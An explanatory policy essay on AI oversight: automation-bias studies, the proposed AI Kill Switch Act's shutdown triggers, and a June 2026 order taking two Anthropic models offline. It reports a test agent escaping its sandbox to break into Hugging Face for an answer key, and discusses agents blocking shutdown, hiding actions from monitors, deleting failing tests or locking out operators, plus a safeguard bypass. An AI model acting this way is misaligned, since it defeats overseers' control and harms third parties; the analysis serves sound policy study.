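In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic AI. They told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the person they picked performed well, though the average payment was only about €4 to €6.

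The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not remove the existing nationality bias. So the overseers failed to correct a system that they knew was biased and were free to ignore.

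Gaudeul and colleagues describe algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants generally followed the AI too little. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its advice, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. The study also found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Telling overseers to be more sceptical would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

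Medical studies provide clearer evidence of automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians each looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This is a share of the errors that remained, so the clinicians may still have made fewer errors overall with AI. But it shows that having an expert check the output leaves a large class of mistakes in place.

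### How the overseer takes the blame

Green's second objection is that once a law names a human as the safeguard, the organisation that chose the system can blame that person when the system fails. This would matter even if oversight worked fairly well.

For example, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had decided to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong.

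Some overseers cannot act in time to prevent harm. Suppose an AI system controlling a machine makes a dangerous change that will cause damage within a minute. If the operator needs 30 seconds to notice the alert and another two minutes to understand it, the damage will happen before they know to press the stop button. An investigator reading the logs later will still see an alert, a trained operator and a working button that nobody pressed. If the law required the provider to compare the operator's reaction time with the speed of the harm, the provider would find this problem before an accident. If people are too slow, the system needs an automatic stop or should not control the machine.

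The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers rather than on individual employees, but it doesn't settle who compensates a victim. The EU had planned a separate directive to make it easier to bring claims involving AI, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025.

### What could make oversight work

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of these studies tested people in poor conditions. The Joint Research Centre experiment gave all the professionals the same authority to overrule the AI and did not compare trained overseers with untrained ones, so it cannot show that training would fail. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also said they could not judge the AI or themselves without feedback on how decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding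 the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends clear guidelines, training, continuous monitoring and data for decision-makers on their own performance.

There is some evidence that overseers can catch errors. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help child-welfare workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Green cites an evaluation that found staff overrode many of its mistakes. The county trains these workers and requires written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. The evaluation doesn't establish which of these measures helped, if any did. Requiring approval might even discourage workers from overriding a bad score.

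The best-supported change is to require people to reach a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion. In some experiments, this led them to make better use of the algorithm. A hospital could have a doctor record a diagnosis before the AI's answer appears. This takes longer, which reduces the savings that probably led the hospital to buy the system, and it is impossible if the system acts continuously.

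Training has a more limited effect. It can reduce some aspects of automation bias, but the research Green reviewed found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. An overseer without authority can do nothing, but American judges had full authority and often used it badly. More time would plausibly help overseers, though none of these experiments isolated its effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that people have neglected the design of both the overseer's screen and the job as a whole.

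Some decisions also need a human for reasons that an accuracy score may miss. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, an applicant with an unusual payment history may have a good explanation that the system cannot take into account. This supports sending such cases to a person, a narrower task than having someone approve every output.

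Green would still allow human oversight but would require government agencies to justify it. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review this justification. If the agency could trust the algorithm only with frequent overrides, it would have to improve the algorithm or not use it.

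The EU could adopt part of this idea through the draft standard's section on testing for automation bias. For example, a provider could give trained overseers 200 realistic cases, 20 of them with wrong outputs, and measure how many errors they caught and how many correct outputs they overruled. To test a stop button, it could stage a failure without warning and measure how long the operator took to bring the system to a safe state. Deployers would need to repeat the tests with their own staff, whose workload and experience may differ. Such tests would cost more than an organisational chart and a training certificate, and overseers might be more alert than usual if they knew they were being tested. But the tests would measure whether people can oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires.

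## Deciding when a government may order a shutdown

A government may want the power to order a shutdown when a company can't or won't stop a dangerous system. The law must then define what triggers that power. Officials who have to wait for harm may act too late, but letting them act on suspicion means they will sometimes shut down a harmless model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, is a useful test case because it sets out both a trigger and a full procedure.

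The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress meets in January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects this year look poor. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. The bill's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Lieu takes the party's fourth-ranking post there.

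### What counts as an incident

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
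3. The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of a loss of control: a system disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

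Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, so the condition that an incident "has occurred" is easier to meet than it first appears. An agent that hides one action from its monitor is enough to meet it.

None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means provoking or attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

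### From the order to the court

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have a veto. The order must be proportionate to the incident and may use any of the four capabilities that companies would have to maintain.

The company then has three deadlines to watch:

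- It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime.
- The Secretary has five days to answer. If no answer comes, the law treats the request as refused.
- The company has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

A company that took the full 48 hours could be offline for a week before it learned the result, and the same official who issued the order would reconsider it. The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding and no expiry date for the order. It also does not require the incident to be ongoing, although a full shutdown would be hard to call proportionate once the danger had passed. Courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill does not remove that power.

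Only the company can bring these appeals. A hospital that relied on the model would have to persuade the company to appeal or find another legal route.

After notice and a hearing, the Secretary could impose a penalty of up to $2 million a day for violating the Act, or up to $20 million a day for violating its provisions on emergency orders. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the higher maximum would equal about 15 days' revenue for each day of violation. A company earning $50 billion a year would make $20 million in about three and a half hours. For a company that large, the Secretary's power to have the Attorney General sue may be a greater threat than the penalty.

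An exception for a "technical defect" could undermine the whole duty. A violation caused by such a defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters presumably had minor faults in mind, but a company that received an emergency order and found that its shutdown mechanism didn't work could argue that it had 30 days to repair the mechanism without penalty.

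### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable, unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. An agent running on these models escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the test, and broke into Hugging Face. Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful* that the agent was looking for the test's answer key.

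Hugging Face reported the breach first. OpenAI disclosed its part about a week later, on July 21, and in August called the incident a "warning shot". According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards in place.

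Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as addressing the problems the incident caused. However, the bill's text may not cover that incident, for three reasons.

The first is the testing exclusion. OpenAI said the incident happened "during an internal evaluation", so on a literal reading the bill doesn't cover anything the agent did in it. A regulator could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, so the agent left the test when it left the sandbox. The regulator's reading seems better for red-teaming, which the bill limits to a controlled environment, but the argument is weaker for "other structured testing", which has no such limit.

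Another question under the bill is whether the agent pursued an unintended goal. The agent was trying to pass the test, as OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI didn't intend the method it used. A court could treat breaking into Hugging Face as a goal in itself, or decide that the agent pursued the right goal in a terrible way.

Finally, the bill covers a company only for technology that it offers to third parties and earns money from. The more capable of the two models did not qualify because OpenAI had not released it. If OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-5.6 Sol, that model might have brought the combined system under the bill, though the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year.

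The sponsors probably didn't choose the wording with this incident in mind, since the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is time-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. News of the breach may still have affected when they introduced the bill.

Other incidents have exposed the same gap. By August 6, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu cited the continuing hacks as a reason to pass the bill quickly.

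Some exclusion for testing is still necessary. Companies test whether their models will hide things or resist shutdown by trying to provoke them into it, and a law that treated every such result as an emergency would discourage these tests. Congress could keep the exclusion but limit it to behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment. The Secretary could not make that change alone. The bill lets the Secretary redefine which companies and technologies it covers, which might bring in unreleased models, but not what counts as an incident.

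### "Can cause" and "has occurred"

Descriptions of the bill often make the condition for ordering a shutdown sound broader than it is. The sponsors' announcement refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". Lieu told CNBC in August that a shutdown might be needed if a finished model turned out to have "some sort of really bad catastrophic risk".

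All three describe a power to act on what a model might do, but the bill's emergency clause requires that an incident has already happened. The words "credible risk" appear elsewhere, in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider making companies able to take, but a company's ability to take a measure is separate from the government's power to order it.

The sponsors say the bill also addresses the problem behind the June order against Anthropic, which officials issued because of what two models could do. The Secretary could not have used the new power against those models if neither had been involved in a covered incident.

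The table applies the bill's definitions to six invented cases, assuming in each that the bill covers the company and its model.

| Case | Covered incident? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody has used it for that | No | Nothing has occurred |
| An agent blocks an instruction to shut down, and staff stop it another way | Yes | Interference is enough, even without harm |
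| A trading agent makes an unintended series of trades and loses $150 million | Yes | The loss is above $100 million |
| A coding agent deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work | Probably | It pursued an unintended goal, and the bill sets no minimum harm |
| A criminal uses a model to do $200 million of damage to a bank | Unclear | The developer did not intend the damage, but the criminal may count as an "operator" who did |
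| An agent escapes from a company's test and breaks into another company | Unclear | It depends on where the test ends |

The first and fourth cases are the most troubling. The Secretary could do nothing about a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, but could open an emergency procedure over a coding agent that cheated on its work. The bill's four examples of a loss of control are more serious than such cheating, but they follow the word "including", so they do not limit the general definition.

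The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown over a deleted test, but it does not limit the reporting duty. A company would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning about it, and a developer whose agents handle millions of tasks could have thousands of small departures from instructions to report. It might report them all, burying the serious ones, or quietly interpret "goal" narrowly to report fewer. A Secretary who disliked a company for other reasons could also easily find a qualifying incident.

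A tighter definition could cover an unintended goal only if it causes serious harm or creates a substantial risk of it. Congress would need a separate trigger for the biological weapons case, based on evidence of what a model can do.

### Why most alarms could be false

A trigger based on risk depends on someone recognising danger before it causes harm. Even a good monitoring system may produce mostly false alarms, because serious incidents are rare.

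Suppose that a monitor checks each model once a week, and that one model-week in 500 contains a real incident. The monitor detects 95% of real incidents and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other weeks. These figures are only an illustration. Over 50,000 model-weeks:

Real incidents: 50,000 ÷ 500 = 100

Correct alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 49,900 × 0.01 = 499

Share of alarms that are false: 499 ÷ (499 + 95) = 84%

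An official who ordered a shutdown after every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six. That error rate depends heavily on how common incidents are. If one model-week in 50 contained a real incident, the same monitor would produce 950 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only 34% of the alarms would be false.

That doesn't mean that officials should ignore an alarm with a 16% chance of being right. Ordering a stop is still worthwhile if:

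chance that the alarm is real × harm prevented > chance that it is false × cost of a needless stop

With the original figures, a shutdown is justified only if the harm it would prevent is more than about 5.3 times the cost of a needless stop. If a one-day full shutdown would cost customers $100 million, a real incident would have to do more than about $525 million of damage that day to justify it. If disabling one capability would cost $4 million and contain the incident equally well, the threshold falls to about $21 million. An alarm far too weak to justify switching off a model for everyone may therefore be strong enough to justify a narrower measure.

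Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the engineering. Stopping a criminal who is misusing a commercial model may only require blocking some internet addresses or the criminal's access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its company noticing may require several broader measures at once. They advise officials to work out where the incident is coming from, then look for the least disruptive measure that will halt it.

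A second check can also help, if there is time for one. Suppose investigators review each alarm, confirming 95% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. About 90 real incidents and 50 false alarms remain, so the share of false alarms drops from 84% to 36%. However, the check delays shutdowns and leaves about five more real incidents unstopped. Those drawbacks are worth accepting when a model is slowly corrupting a company's records, but not when an agent is spreading through hospital networks.

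An immediate full shutdown is most clearly right when the possible harm is very large or irreversible, it is growing faster than investigators can work, and no narrower measure would reliably contain it. The official ordering it doesn't need to be certain, or even to think the alarm is probably real. But the weaker the evidence, the sooner someone else should review the order.

### Whether an official or a court should decide

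Two other proposals from the autumn of 2026 divide the decision differently. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

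California's proposal began in September, when Governor Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cites AI agents that worked to defeat their companies' security measures and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. Newsom did not require a shutdown mechanism in the order but asked experts to consider one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported.

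According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the resulting recommendations, published on November 18, combine the emergency shutdown power with a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsweek reported that the shutdown system would have several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch. The legislature would still have to enact any of these measures.

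| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, at the government's request | State officials |
| Can they act before any incident? | No | Yes, if the risk is imminent | Apparently yes |
| Stage reached | In committee | Anthropic says it will revise the wording on state laws | Awaiting legislation |

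Anthropic's draft would give a company the best protection from a false alarm, because the government would have to produce its evidence in court first. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but "imminent" may be hard to prove. A government might fail the test if it knew a model could help make a biological weapon but didn't know of anyone who planned to use it that way. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the matter after the June order.

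California's plan appears to leave the most to officials' judgment. The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026), a CalMatters story, describes a power over systems that officials "deem dangerous", which would cover the biological weapons case. The legislature could narrow this power by reserving the order for companies that refuse to act. The company, which usually knows its own model best, would then get the first chance to choose a measure. The state would have to set a short deadline for that choice, or a company could delay action by negotiating during the emergency.

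Officials would learn of most incidents sooner under the California recommendations than under Lieu's bill. The recommendations would cut the reporting deadline for most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. Lieu's bill allows 15 days for all incidents. If only the company knows what has happened, the Secretary's emergency power may be useless for the first two weeks.

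A compromise between the federal proposals would let an official order a shutdown of a few days and require a court to approve any extension. The official could act quickly on incomplete evidence, and a mistaken order would expire on its own. Under Lieu's bill, such an order continues until the Secretary withdraws it or a company wins its appeal.

Congress may also limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That could block the 48-hour deadline, though its effect on a shutdown power is less clear. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

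### The critics and the sponsors

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill establishes who would use it but only partly settles what would be shut off, because it allows a proportionate response without ensuring that companies can provide one. The criticism is strongest on when a shutdown would be justified, because the definition of an incident both includes and leaves out so much.

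The sponsors reply that the government needs a "clear authority and process", and that the Commerce Department had to use an export law in June because it had nothing better. They have a point. Officials have already stopped frontier models without a statute written for the purpose, so the alternative to Lieu's bill may be more improvised orders. Alan Rozenshtein argues, in an article summarised by Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. A statute with deadlines and court review would be better, but lawmakers would still need to fix the trigger, because officials could rely on a badly drafted one for years.

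Critics also say the bill would hold back American AI. Lieu compares it with car crash testing and says it would not slow model development. The comparison is loose because carmakers know the crash test in advance and pass it before selling a car, whereas the bill sets no test for developers to pass. Mark Beall, whose organisation supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that companies able to stop their agents will win customers. He may be right, but this is a prediction, as is the claim that the bill would make companies fall behind foreign rivals.

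CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* raises a more specific objection, that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption device designed to let the US government read messages with keys that it held. Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, the company keeps control of the shutdown mechanism and the government can only order the company to use it. An attacker who broke into the Department of Homeland Security could not switch off a model directly. But one who broke into the company might be able to, and the bill sets no security requirements for the mechanism.

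It doesn't require the mechanism to be out of the AI's reach either. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that attacks air traffic control after changing the passwords on its own servers and locking out its operators. A company in that position could receive a lawful shutdown order and be unable to carry it out.

The bill's text does not exempt open-weight models, although Lieu has also said that the bill as written would not affect them. A company that published a model's weights and also earned $500 million from hosting it would meet the definition of a covered company, and would have to be able to stop at least its own copies. Lieu is right in practice about copies on other people's machines, because the Secretary can send an order only to a covered company.

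That limit could be serious in the case that worries the sponsors most. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the organisation able to stop an AI system may not be its developer or owner. If an agent had copied itself to rented servers, the Secretary might need help from a data centre or network operator, but the bill's emergency clause gives no power to order that help.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off the electricity to an AI system quickly enough. Officials would first have to find the building, which might have its own generators. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their connection to the grid. If private firms did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues criticise current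 proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

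## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone's access to both models that night. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model.

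Anthropic had released both models on June 9, and they share the same underlying model. Mythos can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. It made Fable generally available, with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing the model's most dangerous abilities.

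### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

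Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

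The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

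Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as Anthropic's deadline for obeying the written order. According to the Anthropic source, that deadline came from the earlier phone call. The written order took effect immediately.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and had no end date. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. But Reuters, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries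 of concern could obtain the models. The reports probably differ because Lutnick named the risk, as the regulation requires, but not the evidence for it.

### How the outage ended

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he sent a letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter left the restrictions on Fable in place. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

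| | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | June 12 | June 30 | 18 days |
| Fable offline for the public | June 12, about 10 p.m. | July 1 | 18 to 19 days |
| Mythos barred to approved US organisations | June 12 | June 26 | 14 days |

Other published dates are less reliable. For example, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places the June 26 letter one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.

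In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts say no developer can yet build these, so the government seems to have accepted less than it demanded.

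Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Why a partial ban became a total one

The order distinguished between users by characteristics that Anthropic had no reliable way to check. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident, along with organisations not incorporated in the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The letter also covered any destination abroad. If using a model counts as exporting it, Anthropic would have had to treat individual users as follows:

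| User | Licence needed? | What Anthropic would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Location and citizenship |
| Permanent resident in Ohio | No | Location and immigration status |
| Canadian visiting Ohio | Yes | Citizenship and immigration status |
| US citizen visiting France | Apparently yes | Location |

An internet address gives a rough idea of where someone is, though users can disguise it. It does not establish their citizenship, and neither does a credit card. To keep serving only the permitted users, Anthropic would have had to:

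- check an identity document for every individual user
- get each business customer to check the employees who shared its account
- get companies that had built products on Fable to check their own users
- arrange for Amazon, Google and Microsoft to apply the same rules to customers using the models through their cloud services
- separate its own foreign staff from the models

Even a check that caught 99.9% of foreign users would have let through 1,000 of every million who tried. A cautious company facing criminal penalties, with no stated allowance for mistakes, might have shut the models down even if it could correctly identify nearly every foreign user.

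Anthropic could not have built such a system on the evening of June 12, but it may have been able to reopen Fable to some verified Americans before July 1. Large American companies that handle export-controlled technology already check their employees' status, so Anthropic might have started with them. It may have decided this was not worth doing because it expected the ban to end soon. The order made an immediate total shutdown almost unavoidable, but it does not fully explain why the shutdown stayed total for so long.

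The June 26 letter avoided the problem by listing organisations and exempting their foreign employees. Anthropic knows which organisation holds each account, so it could apply that rule without checking anyone's passport. Listing organisations was easier for Mythos, which had few customers, than it would have been for Fable, but the government could have done the same for Fable's business customers.

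CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown, but the shutdown may still have been intended. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and issued the order only after the company refused. If so, cutting off American users of Fable was close to what officials had wanted. American infrastructure defenders' loss of Mythos is more likely to have been unintended, since Lutnick reversed it first. But the Anthropic source's account of the 1 p.m. call suggests that officials wanted Mythos offline too.

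### How dangerous the bypass was

The government could rely partly on Anthropic's own repeated warnings that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the general public. If only safeguards kept Fable's users from Mythos's abilities, a bypass could give those abilities to criminals and foreign intelligence services. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

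Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

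Anthropic has the stronger case about this bypass, at least on the published evidence. It ran the tests itself, but the government has published no evaluation that contradicts them. The company also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both Anthropic's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was out of proportion to the findings.

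The government's position is stronger when judged only by what officials knew on June 12. A bypass with minor results could have been an early sign of a much broader one, and officials had little time to find out. That uncertainty would justify pausing for a few days while experts examined the report. It is a weaker argument for an order that had no end date and covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

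### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department can send one without first making a public rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but usually for dealings with specific parties.

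The letter cited two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use the second power against every foreign person in every country.

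Under existing U.S. export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. The main dispute is whether someone who gets an answer from a model has received any controlled technology.

Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. He also suggests that some of the model's answers could count as technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item such as a cyberattack tool. Another possible argument is that foreign companies could copy a model's abilities through distillation, a practice Anthropic has complained about.

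The arguments against the government are stronger:

- The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.
- In 2016 it said that merely having potential access to technology does not amount to a release.
- The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.
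- The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

These points aren't conclusive, and a court might have accepted a new interpretation. But the government would have had difficulty relying on the theory about dangerous outputs, because the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers. The government's weakest legal claim, that export law covered more than the weights, was also the one that mattered most in practice, because without it Anthropic could have kept serving its customers.

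There was also a dispute about procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the department's letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer concerned "is informed" letters in general and did not settle whether the department could also rely on the emerging-technology law without following that law's process.

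Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order on June 23. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### What the order did to users

Every customer lost both models, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. Legion is the best-documented case. *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (The Star, 2026) reports that Legion's complaint said it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development" and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". No court tested these claims. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to block only the users the order covered. Only Legion's American staff lost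 access because Anthropic couldn't separate those users from the rest.

Cloud providers also had to revoke access, and restoring it took separate work. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. On June 30, Anthropic gave a date for Fable's return to its own products, but promised only to restore it on the three big cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

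The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, including any the company needed to help fix the safeguards. They were exempted for Mythos after two weeks but couldn't use Fable until the controls ended. Nobody has published how many people this affected or how much work it delayed.

Security teams that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost it for at least two weeks. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for other partners in the United States and abroad. No one has published how many vulnerabilities went unfixed as a result, or whether attackers exploited any of them.

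After the order ended, programmers got Fable back in a slightly less useful form. Anthropic said its new classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

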